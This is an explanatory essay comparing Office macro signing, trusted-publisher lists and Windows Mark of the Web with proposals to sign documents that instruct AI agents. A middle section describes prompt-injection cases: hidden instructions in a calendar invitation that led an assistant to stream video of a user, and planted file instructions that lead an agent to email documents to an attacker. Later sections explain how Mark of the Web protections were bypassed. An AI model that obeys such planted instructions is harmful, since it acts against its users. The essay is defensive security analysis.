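# Office macro signing and Mark of the Web as precedents for signed documents that instruct AI agents

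## Macros, digital signatures and instructions to AI agents

A Microsoft Office document can contain a program. When someone opens such a file, Office must either run the program or ignore it, usually before the user knows what the program does. Office has long relied on who signed the program and where the file came from to make this decision. An AI agent, a language model that can take actions such as sending mail or running programs, faces a similar problem. Many of the documents it receives contain instructions, and it should follow some of them and ignore the rest. Some developers now propose signing the documents that instruct agents, much as Office users sign programs.

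### What a macro can do

A macro is a program stored inside an Office document, usually written in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), the programming language that comes with Office. People make macros by typing code or by recording a series of commands for Office to replay. Most macros do tedious tasks, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *How to protect your organization from malicious macros* gives the examples of sorting worksheets alphabetically and unmerging cells. Some companies depend on macros. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* mentions business applications that send out reports containing macros on a regular schedule, and finance departments that need their macros to keep working.

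Businesses depend on macros, so disabling them is disruptive. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guide *Microsoft Office macro security* rates disabling every macro "very high" for security and "high" for business friction. According to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre's older *Factsheet Office macros*, home users mostly kept Office's cautious default settings, while many organisations loosened them so that their legitimate macros would run.

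A macro is dangerous because it runs with the rights of the person who opened the file. If a payroll clerk opens it, it can generally read and change whatever the clerk can. Microsoft (1999), in a white paper on macro security in Office 2000, warned that malicious code, once running, could lower the user's security settings or add itself to the sources that Office trusts. In a 2022 post announcing new restrictions, quoted by SC Media, Kellie Eickmeyer of Microsoft listed malware, compromised identity, data loss and remote access as results of enabling a hostile macro. It is hard to remove a macro's harmful powers and keep the useful ones because they are largely the same. The ability to gather figures from forty spreadsheets, for example, can also be used to steal them.

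### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is data made with a private key. It shows which key signed some content and whether the content has changed since. Suppose Alice, who works in finance, writes a macro that adds up monthly expenses and wants her colleague Bob to be able to tell it is hers.

Alice's software runs the macro through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. Changing the data without changing the hash is extremely hard. Alice has a private key that only she holds and a matching public key that anyone may have. Her software applies the private key to the hash to produce the signature.

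RSA is one of the three signature techniques that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves for the US government. It is based on arithmetic with remainders. In a toy example, Alice's public key is the pair (33, 3), her private key is (33, 7), and the hash of her macro is 4.

- To sign, her software raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
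- To check, Bob's computer raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4.
- Bob's computer then hashes the macro as it arrived. If that hash is also 4, the signature is valid. If someone altered a line on the way, the hash comes out as something else, say 9, and the check fails.

The signature is secure only if nobody can work out the private key, 7, from the public numbers 33 and 3. In this small example, anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and use those factors to calculate the private key. NIST therefore requires the number used in place of 33 to have at least 2,048 bits, which is more than 600 decimal digits, and the signer must keep its two prime factors secret.

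So far Bob knows that the holder of a certain key signed the macro, but he doesn't know who the holder is. As NIST points out, anyone with a key pair could sign something and claim that the signature was the US President's. A code-signing certificate links the key to a name. To get one, Alice sends her name and public key to a certificate authority, an organisation that verifies her identity and then uses its own private key to sign a statement linking her name to her public key. Bob's computer checks that statement with the authority's public key. If the computer doesn't already trust the authority, it looks for a second authority that has certified the first, and so on until it reaches one it trusts.

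Companies can run their own certificate authority for employees, and individuals can use a tool that comes with Office to make certificates that no authority has issued. Microsoft foresaw in 1999 that a virus might arrive with a home-made certificate in the name of "Microsoft Corp." Office would then warn that nobody had authenticated the name.

Certificates expire, and when Office 2000 came out, commercial ones lasted a year. A timestamp keeps a signature usable after the certificate expires. A time-stamping service signs Alice's signature together with the current time, so Bob's computer can tell years later that she signed while her certificate was valid. Office does not add timestamps by default. According to Microsoft's *Digitally sign your VBA macro project*, the signer still has to enter the address of a timestamp server in the Windows registry, the database where Windows keeps its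 settings.

If someone steals Alice's private key, waiting for her certificate to expire is too slow. The certificate authority can revoke the certificate instead, but only after someone notices the theft. To revoke it, the authority cancels it before it expires and publishes the cancellation on a list that other computers can check. A timestamped macro still counts as signed after the certificate expires, but not after the authority revokes it.

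### Authentic and safe

A valid signature shows that a particular key signed a document and that the document has not changed since, but not that it is safe to do what the document directs. Microsoft's *MS13-098* (2013), a notice about a flaw in the company's signature checks, says that a valid signature "does not guarantee that the software is safe to run". Microsoft's *Everything you need to know about Authenticode Code Signing* makes the same point with an imaginary publisher called Bad-Guys-R-Us, whose signature would verify. Malicious code can be signed without any failure in the cryptography, and *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a NIST bulletin, lists the signing of such code as a threat in its own right, alongside the theft of keys.

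A valid signature doesn't prove that the signer wrote the macro or that the rest of the document is unchanged. Microsoft warns in its guide to signing macros that a signature "does not prove that you wrote the project", because another user may be able to replace the signature with a different one. Company administrators also sometimes re-sign other people's work to mark it as approved. A signature also covers only the content that was hashed. Office 2000 hashed the macro but not the body text or spreadsheet data, so anyone could change those and leave the signature intact. This was convenient for people filling in forms, and reasonable while only the macro could do anything. An AI agent, however, may act on instructions in the body text.

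A failed check is also weak evidence about safety. NIST says that no one can infer from it whether the data is correct, and leaves the response to each organisation's policy. An unsigned macro that Bob gets from a colleague may be harmless.

The original argument for code signing was that it would make software safer by making publishers accountable. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing* rests on the premise that people are less likely to distribute harmful code if they must put their name to it. Microsoft's proposed criteria required certificate applicants to pledge not to distribute software that they knew, or should have known, contained viruses. Commercial applicants also had to show financial standing. The argument is reasonable for a firm with a reputation to lose, but accountability does little to deter a thief who signs with someone else's key.

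Inspection is the other way to establish that an authentic macro is safe. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants assessors who are independent of a macro's developers to examine it before anyone signs it. They should check whether the business needs the macro, whether a trusted party supplied it, and whether it shows any sign of malicious code. A signature given after this examination is much more useful because it shows that someone has judged the macro safe. That judgement is still the assessor's, and the signature only lets Bob's computer confirm that the macro is the one the assessor approved.

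### Agents and prompt injection

An AI agent usually takes a request in ordinary language, uses a language model to turn it into a plan, and carries out the plan through tools that connect it to, for example, a mailbox, a file store or a calendar (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, 2025). The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the agent has fetched as a single sequence of tokens, or fragments of words. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a February 2026 essay on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, identifies this as the basic weakness, because nothing in the model's architecture separates trusted instructions from untrusted material.

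Prompt injection attacks exploit this by putting the attacker's instructions in material that an AI system reads, to make the system follow them. The essay recounts a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. The victim only asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, but the assistant read the title and followed the instructions, opening Zoom and streaming video of the victim without their knowledge.

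The essay overstates how strictly traditional computers separate code from data when it contrasts them with language models. Eric Lawrence, who works on security at Microsoft, observes in text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks* that ordinary machines keep programs and data in the same memory and that web pages mix scripts with text. He says both choices led to whole families of injection attacks, and that engineers later added barriers, including a processor feature that separates data from code more clearly. He does not claim to know whether a language model could have a comparable barrier. Office documents also mix programs with text, but a macro sits in a part of the file that Office can identify, so Office can refuse to run it and still display the page. That is enough for most readers, since Microsoft's *Protect yourself from macro viruses* notes that viewing a file or making simple edits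 rarely requires its macros. An instruction written as an English sentence is not in a separate part of the file that Office could disable.

Developers train models to recognise and reject malicious input. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that this helps but class it as a heuristic that offers no guarantee. They also have doubts about asking the user to confirm each sensitive action, since tired or overloaded people approve things they should not. Their stricter principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

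One of their examples is an agent told to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounting department. If the agent is carelessly designed, instructions planted in a file could cause it to email other documents to an attacker. In the safer design, a separate model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is then mistaken for an invoice, which its author could have achieved by simply sending an invoice.

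### A procedure and an invoice

That design works because nobody wants an invoice to direct the agent, but some documents are meant to direct it. Suppose a company gives its bill-paying agent a written procedure: pay approved invoices on the last Friday of the month, get a second approval for anything above £10,000, and never change a supplier's bank details without telephoning the number on file. A supplier then emails an invoice for £8,400, due within thirty days, with a request to send the money to a new account. The agent should obey the procedure and treat the invoice only as information.

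The invoice and the procedure are both plain text, and both contain instructions for the reader. The invoice's instructions are legitimate, since the purpose of an invoice is to request payment. The agent has to treat "pay this account" as a fact about what the supplier wants, then apply the procedure to that fact, which here means making a telephone call. A filter that looked for commands would catch both documents. Restricting the procedure to yes-or-no answers, as in the design for invoices, would leave the agent with no procedure to follow.

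The company's procedure and the supplier's invoice differ in authority. The company has the right to tell its agent how to pay bills, and the supplier doesn't, however honest it may be. Even a genuine signature on the invoice would give it no authority over the payment rules. So besides the signature, an agent's software would need some record of whose instructions the agent may follow. Office has such a record for macros in its list of trusted publishers, the signers whose macros can run without a prompt. Windows also records evidence of origin by labeling files from the internet with the Mark of the Web. Similar evidence might help the software distinguish the company's procedure from the supplier's invoice, and might also help with skill files, which are documents that teach an agent how to do a kind of task.

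However, origin can be an imprecise guide. Lawrence points out that reputable websites carry comments and advertisements by strangers, and a company's shared folder may well contain suppliers' invoices alongside its own procedures.

It is therefore an open question whether evidence of author and origin can be used to decide which documents may instruct an agent. Office has dealt with a narrower form of this question for more than 25 years. In its 1999 white paper, Microsoft expected that once everyone signed their macros, legitimate ones would run without a warning, and any warning that did appear would be meaningful.

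## Signed macros and trusted publishers since Office 2000

### The Office 97 warning and Melissa

Office had no way to stop a document's macros from running until Office 97, which added a dialog box that appeared when someone opened a document containing macros. The user could open the document with its macros, open it without them, or not open it. The dialog did not name the macros' author, and it appeared even for macros the user had written.

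*Microsoft Office XP/2003 Executable Content Security Risks and Countermeasures* (Sovereign, 2005), a guide from the US National Security Agency, listed several faults in this design. People who saw too many warnings stopped reading them. The dialog had a checkbox that turned off all future warnings, and administrators could not stop users from ticking it. Users who disabled the macros couldn't then inspect the code to see whether it was harmless, so they had to take the risk or do without the macro. Microsoft acknowledged in *Protecting Office Documents from Macro Viruses* that the dialog was only as effective as the user's knowledge of the document, and that a cautious user would break any unfamiliar document that needed its macros.

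On 26 March 1999, CERT/CC, a computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, began receiving reports of a Word macro virus called Melissa (CERT/CC, 1999). It arrived attached to an email, usually from someone the recipient knew, with the subject "Important Message From" and the sender's name. If the recipient opened the document with macros enabled, Melissa lowered Word's security setting so that later macros would run without warning. It then mailed itself to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book it could read. It also copied itself into Normal.dot, the template Word uses for new documents, so the victim's own documents became infected and could go out in later mailings. Mail servers slowed or crashed under the load. Office Watch's *Word's Melissa virus is 20 years old* (2019) gives rough estimates of the clean-up cost, from $80 million to over a billion dollars.

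Melissa exploited no new flaw in Word. Microsoft (1999) pointed out that the macro warning was on by default, and Sovereign attributes the virus's spread to people who had switched the warning off or ignored it. Within three days, a variant called Papa appeared, which travelled in an Excel workbook. The email that carried it told readers to "Disregard macro warning." The warning gave them no information that would help them judge whether to follow that advice.

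### Three security levels

Microsoft published its white paper on Office 2000 in the same month. The new version let authors sign their macros and gave users three security levels, High, Medium and Low. Microsoft's *Using Signed Office VBA Projects* sets out how each level treated each kind of macro:

| Macro in the document | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned | Office disables it without a message | User chooses | Runs |
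| Valid signature, signer on the trusted list | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Valid signature, signer not on the list | Runs only if the user adds the signer to the list | User chooses, and may add the signer | Runs |
| Signature fails the check | Office disables it and warns of a possible virus | Office disables it and warns of a possible virus | Runs |
| Office cannot check the signature | Office disables it and gives a warning | User chooses after a warning | Runs |
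| Signature made after the certificate's expiry or revocation | Office disables it and gives a warning | User chooses after a warning | Runs |

The Medium setting was similar to Office 97's, and Microsoft kept it so that companies could keep using macros that were not yet signed. The Low setting was for people who relied on antivirus software. Office 2000 let this software scan each file before it opened, though Microsoft acknowledged that it would miss viruses it did not yet recognise.

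Under Medium, an attacker who altered a signed macro could also keep Office from automatically disabling it by removing the signature. Office disabled a macro if its signature check failed, but only asked the user what to do if there was no signature. High disabled the macro in both cases.

Word 2000 set macro security to High by default because most macro viruses spread through Word documents. At this setting, Word disabled unsigned macros without showing a warning, so careless users could no longer click past one. People who upgraded from Word 97 found that their own old macros stopped working. Microsoft anticipated the complaints and advised these users to sign the macros if they knew them to be safe.

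### The trusted list

When a user with macro security set to High opened a document from a new signer, Office displayed the signer's certificate and greyed out the "Enable Macros" button until the user ticked "Always trust macros from this source". Ticking the box added the certificate to a list that Office 2000 called Trusted Sources. Microsoft now calls the signers on such a list trusted publishers.

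Sovereign objected that the High setting offered no one-time trust. To run a supplier's price calculator even once, a user had to accept every macro that supplier might ever sign, with no further prompts. The user could remove the supplier later, but only through the security settings. Within Office, users could add a signer only by opening a document that the signer had signed, so they made this broad and lasting decision while trying to open one particular file.

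Administrators could take the decision about which publishers to trust away from users. Windows kept each user's list in a part of the registry that the user, or any macro running with the user's rights, could change. On Windows NT 4 and Windows 2000, an administrator could put a list in a part of the registry that ordinary users could not change. Office then ignored the user's own list and greyed out the checkbox. Windows 95 and 98 had no such protection.

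To build the list, the administrator set up a sample computer, opened a document from each approved signer, ticked the box each time and copied the resulting registry entries to the other computers. An administrator who wanted no trusted signers had to add a dummy certificate that nobody would use, because Office used the user's own list if the administrator's was missing. Microsoft suggested naming the certificate "No certificate will be trusted" to make its purpose clear to users.

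### What the signature covered

The signature covered only the VBA code, not the text, cells, slides or formatting. A company could therefore send employees a signed expenses form that they could fill in, reformat and save without a signing key.

Macros often act on the document's contents, which the signature doesn't cover. Suppose a signed macro emails a report to the address in cell B2. Anyone who can edit the file can change the address, and Office will still find the signature valid. Attackers later exploited unsigned cells in more damaging ways.

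Excel 4.0 macros, an older kind written in worksheet cells, could not be signed. Excel also could not fully disable them, so at the High security level it refused to open any workbook that contained them. Some companies still depended on these macros, as did some add-ins that came with Excel, so Microsoft provided a registry setting that let users open such workbooks after a warning. Users had to know for themselves whether a workbook contained a virus.

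Office applied the signature each time the author saved the file. If the author had changed the macro and still had the key, Office signed the new version automatically. This was convenient during development, but if a virus on the author's computer altered the macro, Office could sign that version too. Microsoft told authors to run a virus scanner or compare versions if the code had changed unexpectedly. It also suggested keeping two certificates: an unauthenticated one for daily work, which it proposed calling "Do Not Trust Me, Goofy", and an authenticated one for signing finished macros after a virus check and a code review.

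### Installed add-ins and templates

Office 2000 made one large exception to these rules. A checkbox called "Trust all installed add-ins and templates", ticked by default, let unsigned macros run from certain places, including Word's template and startup folders and the add-ins a user had registered in Excel. People could use tools they had written without constant warnings, which might otherwise have led them to turn security off.

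Sovereign's defence of the exception was reasonable, but it covered only the initial infection. To put a malicious file in one of these folders, an attacker would usually need code already running, and that code could do anything the user could. Melissa, however, copied itself into Normal.dot after infecting a computer, and CERT/CC warned that unpatched copies of Word 97 might trust macros in templates and run them without prompting the user, so one mistaken click could leave the virus there permanently. Sovereign recommended unticking the box and preventing ordinary users from writing to the folders.

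If users unticked it, Excel would prompt them about Microsoft's own Analysis ToolPak and Solver add-ins, because these contained Excel 4.0 macros that nobody could sign.

### Microsoft's bet on universal signing

Microsoft's hope that warnings would become rare and meaningful depended on how many authors signed their macros. Suppose a company receives 1,000 legitimate documents with macros in a year and 5 malicious ones, and that Office warns about every unsigned macro. If authors sign 10% of the legitimate documents and none of the malicious ones, staff see 905 warnings, of which 1 in 181 is justified. If authors sign 90% of the legitimate documents, staff still see 20 false alarms for every real one. At 99%, they see only 15 warnings, and one in three is justified, so most of the benefit comes only when nearly everyone signs.

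There is no known figure for the share of macros that authors signed, in 1999 or since. Indirect evidence suggests that signing never became universal. Later versions of Office let users enable unsigned macros with one click, an option that would have had little purpose if nearly all legitimate macros were signed. Microsoft still urges companies, in its current guidance, to sign the macros they share.

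Office workers also had little incentive to sign their macros. A commercial certificate cost money and needed renewing every year, which was hard to justify for a macro recorded to tidy a spreadsheet. Office could generate free certificates, but these were little use beyond the author's own computer because other people saw a warning. Some organisations addressed this by making signing compulsory. Sovereign reports that US Department of Defense policy required an approved departmental certificate before macros could run in most circumstances.

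### Trusted publishers today

Office 2000 kept its list of trusted signers separate from the one Internet Explorer used for downloaded programs. Office now relies on the Trusted Publishers store, a Windows list of certificates. For volume-licensed editions from Office 2016 to Office LTSC 2024, Microsoft advises companies to manage this list centrally through Group Policy, the Windows system for imposing settings on many computers.

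An administrator first uses Group Policy to copy the signer's public certificate to the computers. The administrator then sets Office to "Disable all except digitally signed macros" and ticks "Require macros to be signed by a trusted publisher". With both settings on, Office blocks macros from unknown signers, even if the signature is valid. The same combination blocks Excel 4.0 macros. Another setting makes Office ignore certificates that are only in a user's personal store, so people without administrator rights cannot add trusted publishers.

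One of Microsoft's two warnings about this system is that every macro validly signed with a trusted certificate will run. If a finance department uses the same certificate for a harmless report macro and a badly tested payment macro, trusting the certificate allows both to run. The department could use separate certificates for different kinds of work, but Office would still check the certificate, not what the macro does.

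The other warning is that the trust applies across Windows and can affect more than Office. Publishers also sign add-ins and other software, so an administrator who wants to allow a spreadsheet macro may extend trust further than intended.

### Australia's Essential Eight

The Australian government recommends a strict version of this system. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, first published the Essential Eight in 2017. These eight baseline defences include restricting Office macros, installing security updates and keeping backups. Organisations move up through maturity levels, each with stricter rules.

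Microsoft has written a guide to meeting the macro rules at Maturity Level Three, the highest. At this level, administrators turn off macros for users without a demonstrated business need. Other users can run a macro only if it runs in a sandbox isolated from the rest of the computer, is stored in a Trusted Location (a folder whose files Office opens with macros enabled), or is signed by a trusted publisher. Users cannot change these settings or enable macros from other publishers.

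The Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of ASD, rates signing by trusted publishers "high" for security, "medium" for business friction and "high" for difficulty. Trusted Locations get the same ratings for security and difficulty but cause more friction. Files there open as read-only, so users must save their work elsewhere, and the macros then stop working. *Microsoft Office macro hardening* describes ASD's model design for cloud systems, which allows only macros signed by a trusted publisher because ASD considers this the least disruptive way for businesses to secure macros.

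ASD is now replacing the framework. iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* reported in June 2026 that the agency wanted guidance less tied to particular technologies. Chris Horlyck, the ASD official in charge of cyber security resilience, said AI agents might get their own chapter, partly because prompt injection differs so much from the threats that conventional controls address. ASD launched the successor in October 2026, according to *ASD Essentials*, and will maintain both frameworks during the transition.

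### The work behind a trusted signature

The "high" difficulty rating reflects how much an organisation has to do before its computers can rely on a signature. It must find out which employees need macros and which macros they use. Office can record attempts to run macros, but it writes them to separate files for each program instead of the central Windows event log. ASD used to require organisations at the upper maturity levels to collect and analyse records of macros running. *Essential Eight maturity model changes* (2025) explains that ASD dropped the rule because Windows had no built-in support for such records and incident responders found them of limited benefit. An organisation may therefore have to ask each department which macros it uses.

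Someone must then inspect each macro. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants assessors with enough VBA training to recognise malicious code. Microsoft's guide describes a simpler check, in which an administrator runs the macro on a disconnected computer kept for the purpose, with antivirus scanning on. A test run can miss code that waits for particular conditions. Melissa, for example, inserted a line about Scrabble scores into the open document only if the minute of the hour matched the day of the month. A test at a random moment would have had about a 1 in 60 chance of triggering this behaviour. Melissa's mass mailing would have been easier to catch, provided the test computer had Outlook and an address book.

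Microsoft and ASD also differ on how far to trust outside publishers. Microsoft prefers trusted publishers to Trusted Locations partly because, in its view, a trusted publisher has shown a commitment to security, whereas every macro put in a Trusted Location needs thorough vetting. The Australian guidance requires a check in both cases. In *Restricting Microsoft Office macros* (2025), ASD adds that the trusted publisher list should ideally contain only certificates the organisation controls, since attackers may steal a supplier's. This policy is safer, but the organisation must then review and re-sign its suppliers' macros as well as its own. Each new version needs another signature, and another review if the signature is to show that the macro was checked.

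The signing key needs protection too. Microsoft warned in 1999 that if an owner kept the key on a computer and left it logged in, anyone passing could sign macros in the owner's name. It suggested a password or a smartcard that the owner could lock away. A stolen key can do more damage when a whole company trusts the certificate, because the thief could sign a macro that would run on every computer in the company without a prompt.

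Finally, administrators have to maintain the list. The Essential Eight requires a review at least once a year, and Microsoft's guide tells administrators to remove any certificate that has expired, no longer has a valid chain of trust or is no longer needed for macros in use. It also recommends a separate policy for each publisher, which makes removal easier. If a company stops using a supplier's macros but leaves the certificate on the list, its computers will still run anything else that supplier signs.

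## How Windows marks files that came from the internet

The Mark of the Web is the label Windows uses for files from the internet. The program that saves the file attaches the label, so unlike a macro signature, it doesn't depend on the author. Office checks for the label when someone opens the file.

### From the inbox to Excel

Suppose a supplier emails Bob a workbook called prices.xlsm, which contains a macro. When Bob saves the attachment, Outlook writes the workbook to his disk with a short note attached. NTFS, the usual file system on Windows disks, allows this because a file can carry hidden extra data in what are called alternate data streams. The note goes in a stream named Zone.Identifier, which stays with the file when Bob moves or copies it to another NTFS disk. He won't see it in the folder, but he can open it in Notepad. Microsoft gives its basic form as two lines:

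```
[ZoneTransfer]
ZoneId=3
```

The first line is a heading, and the number in the second is the security zone the file came from. There are five zones, which correspond to those in Internet Explorer's security settings. Stevens (2025), in *Mark of the Web*, describes them roughly as follows:

| ZoneId | Zone | What belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | This computer | Files from the computer itself |
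| 1 | Local intranet | Sites on the organisation's own network |
| 2 | Trusted sites | Sites the user trusts not to do damage |
| 3 | Internet | Every site that nobody has put in another zone |
| 4 | Restricted sites | Sites that could do damage |

By default, according to Microsoft, only files from zones 3 and 4 get a mark.

A mail program such as Outlook can use a Windows interface to report where it saved a file and where the file came from. Windows then works out the zone and writes the mark. If the file and the page that linked to it belong to different zones, Windows generally records the less trusted one. Some programs write the mark themselves. Firefox does so because the Windows interface can make the browser hang, according to Mozilla's *Downloads*.

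Browsers usually add to the mark the web addresses of the file and the page that linked to it. Microsoft originally left addresses out, mostly for privacy. An older mark, a comment inside saved web pages, did include them, and attackers used Google to find comments containing usernames and passwords. Windows 10 began recording addresses anyway.

Microsoft introduced the Zone.Identifier stream in August 2004 with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. Schmidt (2004), in *Flaws in the security features of SP2*, called it a new feature on 13 August and said that Internet Explorer and the mail program Outlook Express both wrote it. Microsoft's *Attachment execute service* dates the shared Windows service for checking attachments to the same update. Before then, each program had its own checks. Andersen and Abella (2004), in *Part 4: E-mail Handling Technologies*, said Microsoft wanted users to get the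 same treatment whichever program an attachment arrived in.

When Bob opens prices.xlsm, Excel finds the mark and opens the workbook in Protected View, a restricted mode where he can read the prices but can't edit them or run the macro. Excel shows a yellow banner explaining why. If the supplier had sent a program instead, Windows would have used its SmartScreen service to check the program's reputation and signature before letting it run. Since 2022, Office has also used the mark to decide whether to block macros outright.

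### What kind of evidence the mark is

The mark is a note that the receiving computer writes about the route a file took. Its main strength is that the supplier plays no part in writing it, so an attacker who emails Bob a workbook can't choose what Outlook records about it. But anyone who can edit the file can later change the 3 to a 2 in Notepad, and the mark has no signature to reveal the change.

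For this reason, a program shouldn't rely on every mark it finds. Eric Lawrence of Microsoft sets out the rules for developers in *Mark-of-the-Web: Additional Guidance* (2022). A program should get a file's zone from Windows, which considers both the mark and the file's location. A mark of 3 lowers the trust given to a file on a trusted network share, so Windows must treat it as an internet file. But a mark of 0 can't raise the trust given to a file on someone else's server, and Windows must not treat that file as local, because whoever controls the server could have written the mark.

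The mark also doesn't identify the author. If Alice emails Bob a macro from her personal account and a criminal emails him a fake invoice, Outlook marks both files as zone 3. If the criminal's file reaches Bob through a colleague's shared folder, it may have no mark. A signature, by contrast, identifies the signer but not the route the file took.

The greatest weakness is that Windows usually treats unmarked files as trusted, so an attacker only has to remove a mark rather than forge one. Under Office 2000's High setting, by contrast, removing a macro's signature gained an attacker nothing. Treating all unmarked files as suspect would be safer, but Windows doesn't mark files made on the computer itself, so a spreadsheet Bob wrote would also open in Protected View.

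### How files lose the mark

Windows relies on the programs that bring files onto the computer to mark them, and some do so only part of the time. Lawrence tested Outlook 2010 and found that it marked attachments when he saved them but not when he dragged them to a folder. This lapse was odd because six years earlier Andersen and Abella had described Outlook Express passing dragged attachments to the Windows service. For a few years Firefox didn't mark downloads if the user chose Open instead of Save, and Mozilla says Firefox still doesn't mark downloads from a private window. Command-line download tools, including one that comes with Windows 11, generally don't mark files either.

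If a program saves a file first and marks it a moment later, another program may open the file in between. Lawrence suggests saving the file in a temporary folder with a random name and marking it there before moving it to where other programs would look. Windows now does this when it unpacks ZIP files.

Windows stores the mark in an alternate data stream, which FAT32, the file system on some USB sticks, doesn't support. If Bob copies prices.xlsm to such a stick and gives it to Alice, the workbook reaches her without its mark, and copying it to her NTFS disk doesn't restore the mark.

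**Archives and disk images.** An archive such as a ZIP file packs several files into one. When Bob downloads an archive, the browser marks the archive but not the files inside, so the program that unpacks it must copy the mark to each file. In a survey of some popular programs, first published in 2016, Lawrence found that Windows Explorer, WinRAR 5.31 and WinZip 20 copied the mark, but IZArc 4.2 did not. 7-Zip 15.14 copied it if the user double-clicked a program inside the archive, but not if the user extracted the program first.

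The security company Bitdefender reported that 7-Zip's developer, Igor Pavlov, had resisted requests to copy the mark, arguing that adding a stream to every extracted file caused too much overhead in some cases. He added the feature in version 22.00, but Stevens found that users had to turn it on. One setting marks only Office files, which 7-Zip recognises by their file extensions. Other programs copy only part of the mark's data. WinRAR has done this since version 7.10, according to Stevens (2025), in *WinRAR MoTW Propagation Privacy*.

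A disk image, such as an .iso file, is harder to deal with. Windows opens it as a separate disk, and the files on that disk may have nowhere to store a stream. Red Canary's *Mark-of-the-Web Bypass* describes the problem with such containers as "you can't mark that which is un-markable". Microsoft eventually solved this in updated versions of Windows 11. When a program asks for the zone of a file in an .iso, Windows uses the mark on the .iso itself, so nothing has to be written inside the image.

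**OneDrive and SharePoint.** Files that reach a computer through Microsoft's own storage services often have no mark. Microsoft says that neither the OneDrive sync program nor the "Open in Desktop App" command in OneDrive and SharePoint adds one to the files it downloads. This is convenient for colleagues who share macros. But if Bob puts the supplier's workbook in a SharePoint folder and Alice opens it with that command, her copy has no mark, even though the workbook came from the internet a few minutes earlier. If she downloads it through her browser instead, whether it gets a mark depends on which zone her computer assigns to the SharePoint site.

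**Sites in the wrong zone.** An administrator can put the company's SharePoint address in the trusted zone so that Office doesn't block macros in files downloaded from it. Microsoft warns that anyone who can add files to the site can then distribute macros that Office won't block. Trusting a site also gives it extra permissions unrelated to Office. Software may add addresses to the trusted zone without the user's knowledge, or a faulty network configuration may make internet sites look like part of the company's intranet. Conversely, if staff reach a company file server by its IP address instead of its name, Windows may treat it as part of the internet and Office may block macros they need.

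**The Unblock option.** Bob can right-click prices.xlsm, choose Properties and tick Unblock. This removes the mark, and Office will no longer treat the workbook as an internet file. An administrator can do the same with a command. Anyone who later gets a copy of the unblocked workbook will have no mark to warn them. Windows 11 sometimes removes marks itself. When a user runs a downloaded program, Windows deletes the stream that holds the mark once SmartScreen has checked the program's reputation.

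Lawrence calls the mark "valuable, but fragile", which seems right. It is valuable because it requires no effort from users or cooperation from authors, and it covers the most common ways a stranger's file arrives. It is fragile because it depends on a long chain of programs to preserve it, and a program that drops the mark usually gives no sign that it did.

### Flaws in checking and copying the mark

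Attackers have also exploited programming mistakes, not just these ordinary gaps. Security researchers identify publicly known flaws by CVE numbers, which are listed in a shared catalogue. The earliest weaknesses are nearly as old as the mark. In August 2004, Schmidt found that the Windows command prompt ignored it and that Windows Explorer could retain a file's old zone after a different file had replaced it.

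In autumn 2022, criminals spread the Magniber ransomware in script files with malformed digital signatures. The Record reported that the malformed signatures made SmartScreen return an error, which let the files run without the usual warning. 0patch (2022), which makes small unofficial fixes for Windows, released a fix 46 days before Microsoft corrected the flaw, CVE-2022-44698, in December.

Microsoft's correction was flawed. The attackers switched to installer files that caused a similar error, and Microsoft fixed this second flaw, CVE-2023-24880, in March 2023. Google's *Magniber ransomware actors used a variant of Microsoft SmartScreen bypass* (2023) reports over 100,000 downloads of these files since January. Google's browsing protection showed warnings for more than 90% of them, so the number of infections was probably much lower.

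The mistake in both cases was to let a file through when the check on it failed. Microsoft avoided this in a later change to the Management Console, a Windows tool for administrators. Attackers had been sending people console files that could run malicious code if the user accepted a standard warning. According to Lawrence's *Mark-of-the-Web: Real-World Protection* (2024), the console now blocks any file from the internet, with no option to continue, and treats a file as untrusted if Windows can't determine its zone. Almost all legitimate console files come with Windows, so the block inconveniences hardly anyone. Office couldn't be as strict, because people routinely have good reasons to open documents from outside.

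In February 2024 Microsoft fixed CVE-2024-21412, a flaw in how Windows handled internet shortcuts, which are small files that point to a web address. Lawrence explains that the code checked directly for a Zone.Identifier stream instead of asking Windows for the file's zone. A shortcut on an attacker's server had no such stream, so Windows skipped an important security prompt. The programmers had assumed that an unmarked file was safe, even though the shortcut's location alone showed that it came from another computer.

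On 25 September 2024, researchers at Trend Micro found attackers using a flaw in 7-Zip against Ukrainian government bodies and companies. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-0411* explains that 7-Zip didn't properly pass the Mark of the Web on to files in an archive nested inside another archive. The attackers made the inner archive look like a Word document by using a Cyrillic letter in its file extension. They sent some of the emails from Ukrainian organisations' accounts that they had taken over, so a recipient who checked the sender's address would have found nothing wrong.

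Pavlov fixed the flaw on 30 November 2024, and the public advisory (Openwall, 2025) followed seven weeks later. Stevens noted in March 2025 that users still had to configure 7-Zip's marking feature, so the fix presumably made no difference to people who had never turned it on.

The 7-Zip repair also didn't cover one way of opening files. Byeon (2026), in *Trust Propagation Failure in the Recursive-Execution Path of Nested Archives*, tested the repaired version and another archive program, Alzip, on Windows 11. Byeon put a harmless calculator program in a ZIP file inside a second ZIP file that had an internet mark. When Byeon extracted the calculator to the desktop, it kept the mark. When Byeon double-clicked it inside the archive program, both tools created a temporary copy with identical contents but no mark.

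Byeon attributes the problem to the developers repairing the code for extracting files but not the separate code for opening them directly. Records of which functions 7-Zip called support this explanation, but the test used only one program and one arrangement of archives, so it can't show how common the problem is. Byeon recommends that archive programs report each temporary file's origin to the Windows attachment service, so that developers don't have to write code to copy the mark everywhere a program creates a file.

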